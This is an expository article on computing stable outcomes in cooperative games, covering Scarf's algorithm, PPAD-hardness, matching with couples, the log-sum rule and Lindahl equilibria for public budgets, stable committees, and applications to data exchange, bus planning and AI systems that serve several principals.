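The algorithm cannot get stuck. At a corner, there are at most as many fractional weights as remaining constraints. If every remaining agent had at least ℓ + 1 fractional groups, counting memberships would show that there are more fractional groups than remaining agents, because no group has more than ℓ members. This contradiction means that the algorithm can always drop another constraint or has finished. (The full proof also handles one extra constraint, which limits the change in total capacity.)

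In the three-player game, ℓ is 2, and the three pairs start with weight 1/2. The pairs {1,2} and {2,3} may both form, which raises player 2's capacity from 1 to 2. The pair {3,1} cannot block because player 1 prefers player 2. This is reasonable if player 2 is a firm that can take a second partner, but not if player 2 is a person who can be in only one place. For college admissions, Csáji therefore gives a version that changes only the colleges' quotas and never gives a student two places. He estimates that in Hungary, where faculties and the state impose quotas covering several programmes, changing each quota by at most three would be enough.

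### Near-feasible outcomes are also hard to find

The rounding takes polynomial time, but finding the fractional solution may not. When all groups are pairs, Tan's method finds it quickly, so the whole algorithm is fast. Some markets with couples also have fast algorithms. Dean and colleagues give one for couples who apply only to the same hospital together, where changing each capacity by at most one is enough to get a stable matching.

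In November 2026, Csáji proved that finding a near-feasible stable matching in general markets with couples is PPAD-hard, so it cannot be done in polynomial time unless PPAD is in FP. The task is to adjust each hospital's capacity by at most a fixed amount and find a matching that is stable at the new capacities. It is PPAD-hard for every fixed amount, even when each couple lists at most two pairs of posts and a stable matching already exists at the original capacities.

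The proof enlarges the University Dual Admission construction until capacity changes of r places are too small to matter. Each student becomes a block of 24r students, so each node of the circuit has 72r students instead of three. The node's value is 0 if at most 4r of them are away from their home programmes, and 1 if at least 68r are away. Changing a few capacities by r can move some students, but not enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

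Most capacities grow by the same factor K, but the university in each PURIFY gate gets 6.5K places instead of 7K. When the input is 1, the arriving students and the reserves would exactly fill 7K places, so small changes could leave places for some of the output students, and the errors could grow from gate to gate. With 6.5K places, the university clearly has enough room when the input is 0 and clearly too little when it is 1.

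Csáji's result also applies under Nguyen and Vohra's exact guarantee, which changes each capacity by at most two and raises the total by zero to four. The difficulty therefore comes from finding the near-feasible matching itself, not from their use of Scarf's lemma.

The capacities in these hard markets grow with r, and the smallest is 24r. The permitted change is therefore at most about 4% of any capacity, and the theorem does not show whether larger proportional changes would make the problem easy. Reducing every capacity to zero does make it easy, because there are no places to claim and the empty matching is stable.

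## Which stable compromises can be computed quickly?

Stable points are also easy to find in many games where each coalition can claim a share of a common budget proportional to its size. Suppose n people together have n dollars to spend on things everyone can use, such as parks, libraries and bus lines. A coalition can leave with one dollar per member and spend that money as it likes. These are the production games of Martínez Mori and Toriello with one resource and equal contributions. They model both participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city spends part of its budget, and donors who pool their gifts.

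In the hard games of Kintali and colleagues, groups compete for their shared members' time. Here, one person's use of a park doesn't reduce anyone else's, so people with different priorities can still benefit from each other's spending.

### The log-sum rule

Let v_ij ≥ 0 be the value person i gets from each dollar spent on good j. If the group spends x_j dollars on each good j, person i's payoff u_i is the sum of v_ij·x_j over all goods. The log-sum rule chooses the spending plan that maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's payoffs.

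This plan is always in the core. Kroer and Peters (2026), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, credit the underlying result to Fain, Goel and Munagala, who published it in 2016. The proof begins with the effect of spending slightly more on good j. This raises the logarithm of u_i at the rate v_ij/u_i, so it raises the sum of the logarithms at the rate

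r_j = the sum of v_ij/u_i over all people i.

At the maximum, every good that receives money has the same rate, and no other good has a higher one. Otherwise, moving a little money from one good to another would increase the sum.

We can find this common rate by multiplying each r_j by x_j and adding up the results. Since the plan spends n dollars, the total is n times the common rate. Each of the n people also contributes their payoff divided by itself, which is 1, so the total is n. The common rate is therefore 1, and r_j is at most 1 for every good.

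Now suppose a coalition S spends its |S| dollars on some other plan. Each member has a ratio of new payoff to old payoff. Each dollar spent on good j adds at most r_j, and so at most 1, to the sum of these ratios. The sum is therefore at most |S|, so the ratios average at most 1. This means at least one member does not gain, so S cannot block.

In the earlier example, two players each have a favourite good, worth 1 per dollar to that player alone, and a third good is worth 2/3 per dollar to both. Under the log-sum rule, both dollars go to the third good. Each player gets 4/3, so the rates are 3/4 for each favourite good and 1 for the third, and the outcome is stable.

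Maximising the sum of the payoffs themselves can give an unstable result. If two people care only about the park and one cares only about the library, this rule would spend all three dollars on the park, and the library user would leave the group, taking one dollar. The log-sum rule spends two dollars on the park and one on the library. It also needs no common unit of payoff, because multiplying all of one person's values by ten only adds a constant to the sum of the logarithms.

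### Easy to find but hard to recognise

The rates are a certificate that the plan is stable. With 100 people and 100 goods, checking the plan takes 10,000 divisions and 100 sums. But checking whether an arbitrary outcome of the same games is stable is coNP-complete, because a stable outcome can fail this test.

For example, in the production game built from list B in the section on checking, spending everything on the common good is stable. But the rate for each triple's good is 3 × 1/7 + 3 × 13/112 + 2/7 = 17/16. Because this is more than 1, the log-sum rule would give a different plan, and the rates are not enough to show that spending everything on the common good is stable.

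The rates also measure how far a plan could be from stability. If the highest rate is 1.01, the same proof shows that no coalition can raise every member's payoff by more than 1%. This bound is useful because the exact plan may involve irrational numbers. In an example from Kroer and Peters with four people and three projects, two projects each receive (7 − √17)/16 of the budget, or about 18%. The sum of the logarithms is a concave function, so standard methods can approximate its maximum as closely as we like in polynomial time.

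People could also use a simple procedure that they could almost carry out by hand. Spending starts out equal across the goods. In each round, every person divides their dollar among the goods in proportion to the payoff each good gave them in the previous round. In the two-player example, spending on the third good starts at 0.67, rises to 0.80 and then 0.94, and exceeds 99% of the budget after 20 rounds. Thomas Cover published this procedure in 1984, but nobody had a bound on its speed until Zhao found one in 2023. Kroer and Peters found the same bound independently. It guarantees that after t rounds with m goods, the sum of the logarithms is within n·ln(m)/t of its maximum.

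### Spending caps

Many projects can use only a limited amount of money, and the log-sum rule can fail when there are such caps. Kroer and Peters give an example with three people, here called Ann, Bob and Cem, who contribute two dollars each. Ann and Bob both like a shared project that can absorb at most three dollars. Each person also has a personal project with no cap. Every dollar is worth 1 to anyone who likes the project it goes to.

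| Plan | Shared project | Ann's, Bob's and Cem's projects | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum rule | 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Ann and Bob leave | 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3.5, 3.5, 0 |
| A stable plan | 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |

Ann and Bob already get 3 each from the shared project, so the log-sum rule spends the other three dollars on Cem, who contributed only two dollars. Ann and Bob can both do better by spending their own four dollars themselves. But even with caps, no coalition can more than double every member's payoff under the log-sum rule.

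The stable plan in the last row is a Lindahl equilibrium, which Duncan Foley formalised in 1970. Each person has their own price for each good, and the prices for a good add up to at most one dollar per dollar spent on it. Everyone can afford the same plan at their own prices, and nobody can afford a plan they like better. Here, Ann and Bob each pay half the cost of the shared project and the full cost of their own projects.

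Such prices also certify that an outcome is stable. If every member of a coalition S preferred another plan, it would cost each of them more than their own budget at their personal prices, and so more than S's budget in total. But the prices for each good add up to at most one dollar per dollar of spending, so the plan would cost the members no more than S spends on it. S therefore cannot fund the plan from its budget. Without caps, the log-sum outcome is a Lindahl equilibrium in which the price of good j to person i is v_ij/u_i.

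Foley's existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it provides no fast algorithm. Fain and colleagues asked in 2016 whether one exists when goods have caps, and the question stayed open for almost a decade. Kroer and Peters answered it with a new optimisation problem, in which b_ij is the amount that person i contributes to good j and x_j is the total contributed to that good. The problem is to maximise the sum of

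b_ij·log(v_ij) + b_ij·log(x_j/b_ij)

over all people and the goods they value, subject to everyone's budget and every good's cap. The first term rewards people for contributing to goods they value highly. The second is zero when one person pays for a good alone, and for a given x_j it is greatest in total when the contributors pay equal amounts. Without caps, this problem has the same solutions as the log-sum rule. With caps, its solutions are still Lindahl equilibria, provided that we first rescale the values so that every value above 0 is also above 1.

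A game with caps can have many Lindahl equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob have one dollar each, the shared project is capped at one dollar, and each person also has a personal project. Any division of the remaining dollar between the personal projects is stable, even if Ann's project gets all of it. The new method divides it equally.

### What is exact and what is approximate

An exact solution of this optimisation problem is exactly stable, but algorithms only approximate the solution. For any ε above 0, Kroer and Peters's algorithm finds a plan that exceeds the budget by at most ε. No coalition can make every one of its members more than ε better off than under this plan. The running time is polynomial in the length of the input and the number of digits of accuracy.

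Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, adapt the method to elections in which a committee can include fractions of candidates. Their committee may exceed the number of seats by ε, but no coalition can block it. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a fractional committee that is exactly stable and stays within the seat limit. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) describes the fractional core as computable in polynomial time, but this is known only up to a small error.

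The error is unlikely to matter for a city budget, and the method is fast enough to use. The slowest case Kroer and Peters tested, a Warsaw vote with 14,897 voters and 134 projects, took about 25 minutes on a standard solver, including the time to set up the problem.

Caps can also represent diminishing returns. If a park is worth 3 per dollar for the first ten dollars and 1 per dollar after that, we can replace it with two projects, the first capped at ten dollars. This lets us find approximately stable plans quickly for a wide range of preferences. In markets for private goods, by contrast, computing an equilibrium with the same kind of preferences is PPAD-complete.

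All these methods assume that people report their values truthfully, but some people can gain by lying. Suppose Ann values only the park, while Bob values each dollar for the library at 1 and each dollar for the park at 0.8. The log-sum rule spends both their dollars on the park, so Bob gets 1.6. If Bob claims to value only the library, the rule spends one dollar on each, and Bob gets 1.8 by his true values. Kroer and Peters point out that every rule has this problem if it always chooses a stable plan that nobody could improve on without making someone worse off.

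### Electing whole candidates

A committee election is like a budget of seats in which each candidate gets one whole seat or none. As in the section on checking, n voters approve any number of candidates, k candidates win, and a group can claim one seat for every n/k members. In 2017, Aziz and colleagues asked whether a stable committee always exists.

One promising rule was proportional approval voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. A voter who approves u members of a committee adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/u to its score, and the committee with the highest score wins. This sum grows roughly like the logarithm of u, so PAV is a whole-number version of the log-sum rule. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* proves that PAV always chooses a stable committee for at most seven seats. With eight seats, at least one of the committees tied for the highest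 score is stable.

But others may not be. Becker and colleagues give an example with four voters and eight seats, so any two voters can claim four seats:

- Voters 1 and 2 both approve candidates A and B.
- Voter 1 also approves C, and voter 2 also approves D.
- Voters 3 and 4 both approve the same six other candidates.

A committee of A, B and the six others has the highest possible PAV score. But voters 1 and 2 could use their four seats to elect A, B, C and D, which would give each of them three approved winners instead of two. PAV fails here for the same reason as the log-sum rule with caps. Voters 1 and 2 both approve A and B, who fill only two of their four seats, and the rule gives the other two seats to the other voters.

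Peters and Skowron proved in 2020 that no rule can always choose a stable committee if it considers only how many approved winners each voter gets, so a different formula for the score would not be enough.

Another approach is to start with a stable fractional committee and round it. Becker and colleagues showed in May 2026 that with at most five different ballots, some whole committee always gives every voter at least their fractional payoff, rounded down to a whole number. Such a committee is stable, because any voter who gains from a deviation gets at least one more approved winner, and so would also gain over the fractional committee. With six ballots, there may be no such committee. In one example, three seats are to be filled and the voters form two groups of three, where each pair within a group has one candidate whom only that pair approves. Electing half of each candidate gives every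 voter a payoff of 1, but any three whole candidates leave at least one voter with nothing. Committees that leave only one voter with nothing are still stable, because one voter can claim only half a seat. Becker and colleagues found similar repairs for every way that rounding can fail with up to seven different ballots, which proves that a stable committee always exists in those cases.

### Payments that prove stability

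In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that every approval-based election, regardless of size, has a stable committee. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. The ABCVotingLean project has verified the existence theorem in Lean.

Their proof uses the stronger condition mentioned in the section on checking, called core+, which also rules out fractional deviations. In a fractional deviation, each voter i takes part to a degree y_i, and the coalition proposes a quantity z_c of each candidate c. The coalition can afford this if the sum of the y_i is at least q times the sum of the z_c, where q = n/k is the number of voters per seat. If voter i approves u_i members of the current committee W, the deviation must satisfy

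(the sum of z_c over approved candidates outside W) + (the sum of the smaller of y_i and z_c over approved members of W) ≥ (u_i + 1)·y_i.

When every y_i and z_c is 0 or 1, this is an ordinary blocking coalition. Allowing fractions makes more deviations possible, but it also lets linear programming search for them. By the duality theory of linear programming, there is no fractional deviation exactly when there is a system of payments with these properties:

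- **P1.** Each voter has a budget of 1, which they divide between payments to approved committee members and a reserve.
- **P2.** No payment is larger than the reserve of the voter who makes it.
- **P3.** For each losing candidate, the reserves of all the voters who approve that candidate add up to less than q.
- **P4.** Each committee member receives at most q in total.

To see why these payments rule out a blocking coalition, suppose a coalition S wants to replace the committee with a set of candidates T. Imagine that each member of S makes their usual payment to every approved committee member who is also in T, and pays their whole reserve to every approved newcomer. (A voter may have to pay the same reserve several times, so these payments are only a device for the proof.)

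Each member of S approves more candidates in T than in the committee, so they gain a different newcomer for every approved committee member they lose, plus at least one extra. By P2, they pay each replacement at least as much as the committee member it replaces, and they pay the extra newcomer a full reserve. By P1, each member of S therefore pays at least 1, and the coalition pays at least |S|. But committee members in T receive at most q each and newcomers receive less than q each, so the total is less than q|T|. S therefore has too few members to claim |T| seats.

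In the example with eight seats, q is 1/2. The committee of A, B, C, D and four of the others has a simple certificate. Voter 1 gives 1/4 each to A, B and C, and keeps 1/4. Voter 2 does the same with A, B and D. Voters 3 and 4 each give 1/5 to each of their four winners and keep 1/5. A and B each receive 1/2, the limit, and the reserves of each losing candidate's supporters add up to 2/5.

The unstable committee has no certificate. A and B can receive at most 1 between them, so voters 1 and 2 must keep at least 1 in total. At least one of these voters therefore has a reserve of at least 1/2, which violates P3 for that voter's own candidate, C or D.

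### The harmonic entropy rule

It remains to show that some committee always has such payments. If each voter divides their budget equally among their approved winners and the reserve, a committee with the highest PAV score satisfies P1, P2 and P3, but some winners may receive more than q. Becker and colleagues therefore devised a rule that enforces P4 from the start and makes the payments as equal as P4 allows.

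The rule scores each voter's division of their budget by a quantity called harmonic entropy. If a voter divides the budget into d equal parts, the score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), which is the voter's PAV score when there are d − 1 approved winners and a reserve. An unequal division can be made equal by repeatedly adding a new part, each time taking money from the largest parts until they are level with the new one. Each addition must raise the score by the size of the largest part before the change, so subtracting these increases from the final score gives the original score.

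For example, suppose a voter keeps 1/2 in reserve and pays 1/4 to each of two winners. One step moves 1/4 from the reserve to a new part, which leaves four equal parts with a score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. The largest part was 1/2, so the original score is 11/6 − 1/2 = 4/3. Three equal parts would have scored 3/2.

The value of a committee is the highest total score that payments satisfying P1, P2 and P4 can achieve, and the committee with the highest value wins. In the example, this reverses PAV's order:

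| Committee | PAV score | Harmonic entropy value | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and six others | 7.90 | 7.57 | No |
| A, B, C and five others | 7.90 | 7.79 | Yes |
| A, B, C, D and four others | 7.83 | 7.83 | Yes |

The winning committee also satisfies P3. Suppose it did not, so that the supporters of some losing candidate c had reserves of at least q in total. We could then improve the committee in two steps:

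1. *Add c.* Each supporter creates a new part of their budget, as above, and uses it to pay c. Their score rises by the size of their largest part, which is their reserve, so the total rises by at least q. If c would receive more than q, a mixture of the old and new payments brings this down to q and still raises the total by at least q.
2. *Remove someone.* There are now k + 1 members. Voters spend their reserves on approved members who have received less than q, for as long as they can. Since the voters have n in total, some member receives at most n/(k + 1). Remove this member and let the supporters keep those payments as their new reserves. If the payments before this step were chosen suitably, the total score falls by at most n/(k + 1).

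The value of the committee would rise by at least n/k − n/(k + 1), which is more than 0. This is impossible because the committee already had the highest value.

GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers. They first asked it for a better approximation, and later suggested that it aim for core+.

### Finding the committee by swapping candidates

Finding the committee with the highest value is NP-hard, but the proof only requires a committee where no swap of one winner for one loser raises the value by n/(k(k + 1)) or more. The algorithm starts with any committee and makes swaps that raise the value by at least half this amount, until no such swap remains. Linear programming computes the values accurately enough to find these swaps.

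The value cannot exceed n times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so there are at most 2k(k + 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) swaps. This limit is 391 for eight seats and about 105,000 for a hundred, however many people vote. Anyone can then use the payments to verify that the committee is stable.

The committee may still be wasteful, meaning that some voters prefer another committee and nobody likes it less. Stability allows this because a coalition blocks only if all its members gain. The committee with the highest value is never wasteful, but the one the algorithm finds might be. Becker and colleagues cite a proof by Dong that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always avoid waste while guaranteeing even a much weaker form of fair representation than stability. With at most five different ballots, the earlier rounding method can find, in polynomial time, a committee that is both stable and not wasteful.

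### Earlier approximations

Before this result, researchers looked for committees that were nearly stable. One approach required a blocking coalition to be larger than usual by some factor. With 100 voters and 10 seats, for example, 30 voters can normally claim three seats, but with a factor of 2 they would need 60.

In 2020, Jiang, Munagala and Wang proved a result implying that a factor of 16 is always enough, but they had no algorithm for finding the committee. Gao, Sun and Vondrák (2025), in *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections*, reduced the factor to 3.651 and gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm starts from a Lindahl equilibrium for a smaller committee, which Kroer and Peters first showed how to compute. It then at least doubles each candidate's share, up to a whole seat, and draws candidates at random using the resulting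 shares as probabilities. The draw is designed so that few voters get less than they had in the equilibrium. Next, the algorithm adds candidates whom many of the dissatisfied voters approve, and uses the remaining seats to repeat the process for those who are still dissatisfied.

In September 2026, Lin and Wang proved that a method Phragmén proposed in the 1890s achieves an approximation factor of 2. The exact algorithm supersedes all these results for approval ballots, but approximations are still necessary when voters have more complicated preferences.

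### Beyond approval ballots

A stable committee may not exist when voters can give candidates different scores. An example is two copies of the three-player game from the first section. Each copy has three voters and one candidate for each pair of them, worth 2 to one member of the pair and 1 to the other. With six voters and three seats, any two voters can claim a seat. One of the copies gets at most one seat, and whichever candidate fills it, two of that copy's voters prefer another candidate and can claim a seat for that candidate.

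Requiring every member of a blocking coalition to gain by a large factor does not solve the problem. If we replace each 2 by 1,000, the blocking pair has one voter whose payoff rises from 1 to 1,000 and another whose payoff rises from 0 to 1. Munagala and colleagues therefore let a coalition block only if each member's payoff would exceed a given multiple of what that member would get from the committee plus any one additional candidate. They proved in 2022 that a factor of 9.27 is enough when each voter's payoff is the sum of their scores for the winners.

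Their proof also starts from a Lindahl equilibrium with caps. Nobody could compute one quickly at the time, so their polynomial-time algorithm achieved only a factor of 67.37. Kroer and Peters have since shown how to compute one quickly, so a factor of 9.27 is now achievable in polynomial time.

Stable outcomes are harder to guarantee when candidates have different costs, as when a city must fund each project fully or not at all. If a voter's payoff is the total cost of the winning projects they approved, there may be no stable outcome even with three voters. If the payoff is the number of those projects, a stable outcome may always exist, but Becker and colleagues still listed this as an open question in May 2026.

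The most general results allow voters to rank committees in any way, as long as adding a candidate never makes a committee worse. Jiang and colleagues proved that there is always a committee no coalition can block if blocking requires a coalition 32 times the usual size. Gao and colleagues report that later work reduced this factor to 6.24. As of August 2025, however, nobody knew how to compute the kind of equilibrium that proof depends on.

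## Does the algorithm take exponentially long in practice?

Scarf's algorithm can follow exponentially long paths, and finding a stable point is PPAD-complete. But we can't infer from either fact how long the algorithm takes on games that people want to solve. The few published experiments are encouraging, but they include almost no large or deliberately difficult games.

### Organisations that exchange data

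Machine-learning models improve with more data, so hospitals, banks or car makers could all gain by training on one another's records. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* defines an exchange by the fraction of each agent's dataset that every other agent may train on. The recipient cannot pass the data on, because it receives only the corrections that the data imply for its model. An agent's payoff is the benefit from the data it receives minus the harm from sharing its own, such as a risk to privacy or the loss of a competitive advantage. A coalition that leaves can exchange data only among its members.

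This game is balanced if benefits are concave and costs are convex, for much the same reason that Shapley's markets are balanced. All the agents together can carry out the weighted average of the exchanges that the coalitions in a balanced collection would choose. With concave benefits and convex costs, this gives each agent at least the average of what the agent's own coalitions would provide.

The argument fails when data are useful only in bulk. The paper gives an example with three agents, where anything much less than a whole dataset is worthless and sharing with two agents at once costs too much. When agents 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 1 exchange datasets, the first-named agent gets 0.25 and the other gets 0.125. These payoffs are one-eighth of those in the first section's three-player game. The three agents could also share in a circle, but one would lose by it, so no exchange is stable.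 If half a dataset brought half the benefit at half the cost, each pair could exchange halves, and everyone would get about 0.19, more than the 0.125 that balancedness requires. Without the conditions on benefits and costs, deciding whether a stable exchange exists is NP-hard.

Even with these conditions, finding a stable exchange is PPAD-hard. The proof starts from a fractional stable matching problem with groups of three and adds two agents to each group. One of the added agents is a hub, whose benefit equals the smallest amount of data that any of the other four sends it and whose cost depends on the largest amount it sends to any of them. This makes all five exchange data at nearly the same level, which represents the group's weight. An original member who shares more than one dataset's worth in total incurs a very large cost, so the weights at each member sum to at most about 1. If a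 group could block the matching, its five agents could block the exchange by dropping their other partners and sharing fully with one another. The problem is therefore PPAD-hard even if only coalitions of up to five agents can block.

### A simulation with up to 27 agents

The paper also tests Scarf's algorithm on agents who want to estimate delays along their routes through New York. The road map has about 4,400 nodes and 9,600 road segments. Each agent has a random route and starts with between four and nine measurements of the delay on each segment. Agents whose routes overlap can share measurements, and each agent's benefit is the reduction in the total variance of its estimates.

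The simulation draws each route by picking a random starting point, a random distance of at least five segments, and a random destination at that distance. The number of agents ranges from 3 to 27 in steps of three, with 20 draws for each size. Only coalitions of three can block, and the algorithm searches for a point in the ε-core with ε = 0.1.

The algorithm took 238 rounds on average and never more than 1,434, with one pivot of each kind per round. Its average running time rose from 0.001 seconds with three agents to 38 seconds with 27. Preparing the matrices took far longer, because the program had to solve an optimisation problem for each payoff vector that a coalition might attain. The table gives the two extreme draws with 27 agents, run on an ordinary laptop.

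| Draw with 27 agents | Columns in the matrices | Time to build the matrices | Time to run Scarf's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least expensive | 533 | 151 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Most expensive | 9,198 | 9,822 seconds | 118 seconds |

The paper's introduction describes the growth in the number of rounds as linear, but its results section calls it "seemingly quadratic". Tests at nine sizes, up to 27 agents, are too few to rule out slow exponential growth. If the number of rounds rose by 30% with each extra agent, it would average about 243 over these nine sizes, close to the observed figure, but would reach about 250 billion with 100 agents.

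The instances may also have been easy. Sharing the measurements for one segment with one other agent costs at most 0.009, assuming an agent-specific multiplier in the cost formula is 1, so an agent must make at least 12 such transfers before its costs exceed 0.1. If everyone shares everything, all agents get the greatest possible benefit, and a coalition that leaves can gain only by saving costs. Its members can each gain more than 0.1 only if sharing was costing each of them more than 0.1. In the smaller instances, where few routes overlap, full sharing may already have been in the 0.1-core.

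The simulation also does not conflict with the hardness theorem, which covers only exact stability. It shows that the algorithm is usable for a few dozen agents when coalitions are small and the margin is large.

### Couples looking for two posts

Job markets for doctors are a more established use of Scarf's algorithm. Biró, Fleiner and Irving, in *Matching Couples with Scarf's Algorithm*, treat each single doctor, couple and hospital as an agent. Each application is a group made up of either a doctor and a hospital, or a couple and the hospitals where they want to work. If both partners apply to the same hospital, their group takes up two of its places, and the hospital ranks the couple by the weaker partner.

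If the algorithm's output consists of whole numbers, it is provably a stable matching. A fractional output doesn't show whether a stable matching exists, so the algorithm is only a heuristic, a method that often works but isn't guaranteed to. The methods that real programmes use are also heuristics, because deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-hard in these markets.

Biró and colleagues compared Scarf's algorithm with heuristics from the American and Scottish programmes for placing junior doctors. Scarf's algorithm did better than all of them when a high proportion of the applicants were couples. Couples are a small minority in most such programmes, but in some markets most single applicants seek two places at once, which makes them equivalent to couples. In Hungary, trainee teachers usually apply for pairs of subjects. From 2000 to 2005, every junior doctor in the Scottish scheme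 needed both a medical and a surgical post.

Finding even a fractional solution with couples is PPAD-complete, yet the algorithm performs well in practice, and *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* describes this gap as not well understood. For marriage markets, experiments had shown that the algorithm converges quickly when small changes to the input break ties, and Faenza and colleagues later proved that a suitable change of this kind guarantees a polynomial number of pivots. No such explanation is known for markets with couples.

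### Bus services for Chicago

Martínez Mori and Toriello apply a different algorithm to a larger problem. They model Chicago's buses as a production game whose players are the city's 77 community areas and whose goods are 499 bus lines. They estimate demand from 70,524 ride-hailing trips taken on 1 July 2024. Each trip adds a dollar to the budget of the area where it starts and a dollar to the budget of the area where it ends. A line has full value for a trip if it stops within 400 metres of both ends, and the value falls to zero at 1,600 metres. An area's payoff depends on the average value of each line to its riders and on how often the line runs.

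They looked for the best stable plan under each of two goals. The coverage goal is to maximise the lowest payoff of any area, and the ridership goal is to maximise the average payoff, weighted by the areas' budgets. Their algorithm first finds the best plan while ignoring coalitions. It then uses integer programming to search for a coalition that could block this plan, and adds a linear constraint that excludes the plan but no stable one. It repeats these steps with the new constraint. They ran 100 rounds for each goal on a laptop and allowed five minutes per search, so the searches for one goal could take up to about eight hours.

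Neither final plan was stable. The gains available to blocking coalitions fell sharply in the first 20 to 30 rounds, then levelled off. At the end, some coalition could still multiply every member's payoff by about 1.5 under the coverage goal and by about 2 under the ridership goal. Progress stalled because new constraints were nearly parallel to earlier ones and caused numerical errors.

The constraints still changed the plans considerably. The first ridership plan spent the whole budget on a single downtown line. Requiring each area to get at least what it could get alone produced a sparse network of suburban lines as well as frequent downtown service. A coalition of twelve areas in the south could block this plan too, with a denser network of its own. The first coverage plan was a wide grid of suburban lines, which six neighbouring areas in the north could block in favour of better service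 along their own corridor.

Each plan scored worse on its own goal as the constraints accumulated. The best-served quarter of riders gained a great deal under the coverage goal but lost a great deal under the ridership goal, so stability does not consistently favour either the better-served or the worse-served riders. The data also affect which coalitions are powerful. Ride-hailing users tend to be young and wealthy, and their trips are concentrated in the north, which has larger budgets as a result.

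It is easy to find a stable plan for Chicago if any stable plan will do. Money is the only resource and no area places a negative value on any line, so the log-sum rule works if we weight the logarithm of each area's payoff by the area's budget. The proof for equal budgets still works if we also weight each member's ratio of new to old payoff by that member's budget. The hard part was finding the stable plan that best served a separate goal. Martínez Mori and Toriello suggest that future algorithms could start from a core plan that is quick to compute, and the weighted log-sum plan would be one.

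### Does worst-case hardness matter?

Some complexity theorists argue that a solution concept is a poor prediction if no computer can find the solution. If people bargaining with one another always reached a stable point quickly, and we could simulate their bargaining efficiently on a computer, we would have a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem. So unless PPAD is in FP, no bargaining process that we can simulate efficiently reaches a stable point quickly in every balanced game. For the same reason, stability is a doubtful target for an organiser, who may be unable to reach it.

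Whether an unstable agreement lasts depends on how easily people can recognise a blocking coalition. If a short list contains all the relevant coalitions, the parties can see that the agreement is unstable and may keep renegotiating. If there are too many coalitions to list, the agreement may last because nobody notices how to improve on it. In the Chicago study, every search for a coalition to block a coverage plan finished within five minutes, but many searches against ridership plans ran out of time. Martínez Mori and Toriello suggest that some groups may therefore find it harder than others to see how to organise against a plan.

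Defenders of the algorithm reply that the hard games are artificial, since they are built from circuits that don't resemble any real group of people. They also point to the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponentially many steps on some constructed problems but has worked well in industry for decades. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* makes this comparison to suggest that stable exchanges may be practical to compute despite the hardness result.

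The comparison with the simplex method is weaker than it looks, because other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. The simplex method's bad examples therefore don't show that linear programming is hard. PPAD-hardness applies to every algorithm, so none can find a stable point in polynomial time unless all problems in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

One good explanation for the simplex method's speed does not carry over to these games. Spielman and Teng showed in 2001 that if we add small random errors to any linear programming problem, a version of the simplex method solves it in polynomial time on average. Small errors do not make the hard games easy in this way, because their difficulty lies in the players' rankings. In the hard games with payoffs from 0 to 3, random errors smaller than 1/2 leave every ranking unchanged, and a stable point of the altered game still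 gives a stable matching of the original one.

Scarf's algorithm also gives its user less freedom than the simplex method. According to *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs*, the user's only choice is which column leaves when there is a tie. This restriction sometimes helps. With the paper's rule for choosing the leaving column, the simplex method can make exponentially many pivots that change no weights, while Scarf's algorithm never makes such a pivot on the tree-based hypergraphs the paper studies.

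But if there are no ties, no choice of pivot remains, and the path may be long. The examples of Edmonds, Gaubert and Gurvich are of this kind, but another method solves them quickly. In contrast, no polynomial-time method solves all the games that come from circuits, unless PPAD is in FP. Since each pivot takes polynomial time, Scarf's algorithm must then need more than polynomially many pivots on some of these games. Nobody seems to have published a test of the algorithm on them.

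Tests on random games cannot fill this gap, because they only show how the algorithm behaves on games drawn in a particular way, and a random draw is unlikely to produce the overlapping loops that make a circuit work. However, if the cryptographic assumptions discussed earlier hold, we can choose secret numbers at random, build an END-OF-LINE problem from them and translate it into a balanced game, and almost every game drawn this way would be hard. For a particular application, the most informative test would use real participants' preferences and add agents until it was clear how fast the running time grows.

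Someone with a single game to solve can run the algorithm and see whether it finishes. If the coalitions are listed explicitly, checking the answer is easy, so the main risk is running out of time. Stopping Scarf's algorithm early gives no stable point, because its two sets of columns give one only once they coincide. The standard simplex method, by contrast, leaves a feasible solution when interrupted, usually better than the one it started with.

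## What does this mean for an AI system serving many principals?

An AI system often acts for several people or organizations, called its principals. For example, a hospital's scheduling system serves doctors, nurses and patients. The system follows a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and each policy gives each principal some payoff. If the system must choose a policy that no group of principals would do better by rejecting, it is looking for a stable point of an NTU game. The principals are the players, and V(N) contains the payoffs that the possible policies can give them.

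### What a group could get by leaving

V(S) depends on what a group can do if it rejects the policy. The group might run its own system. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes people who think a system serves them badly and pool their resources to build another. In that case V(S) depends on the group's money, data, computing power and legal rights, so richer groups can demand more. Or the group might control a share of the existing system, such as a fraction of its running time. In that case the operator sets the shares, and the shares and the members' payoffs determine V(S).

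Separate systems are harder to describe because they may compete or conflict. What a group can secure then depends on how everyone else responds, but Shapley's definition counts only what the group can secure whatever the others do. A group may also be unable to leave. For example, a dissatisfied region may have no legal way to replace a system that its national government has adopted for all citizens.

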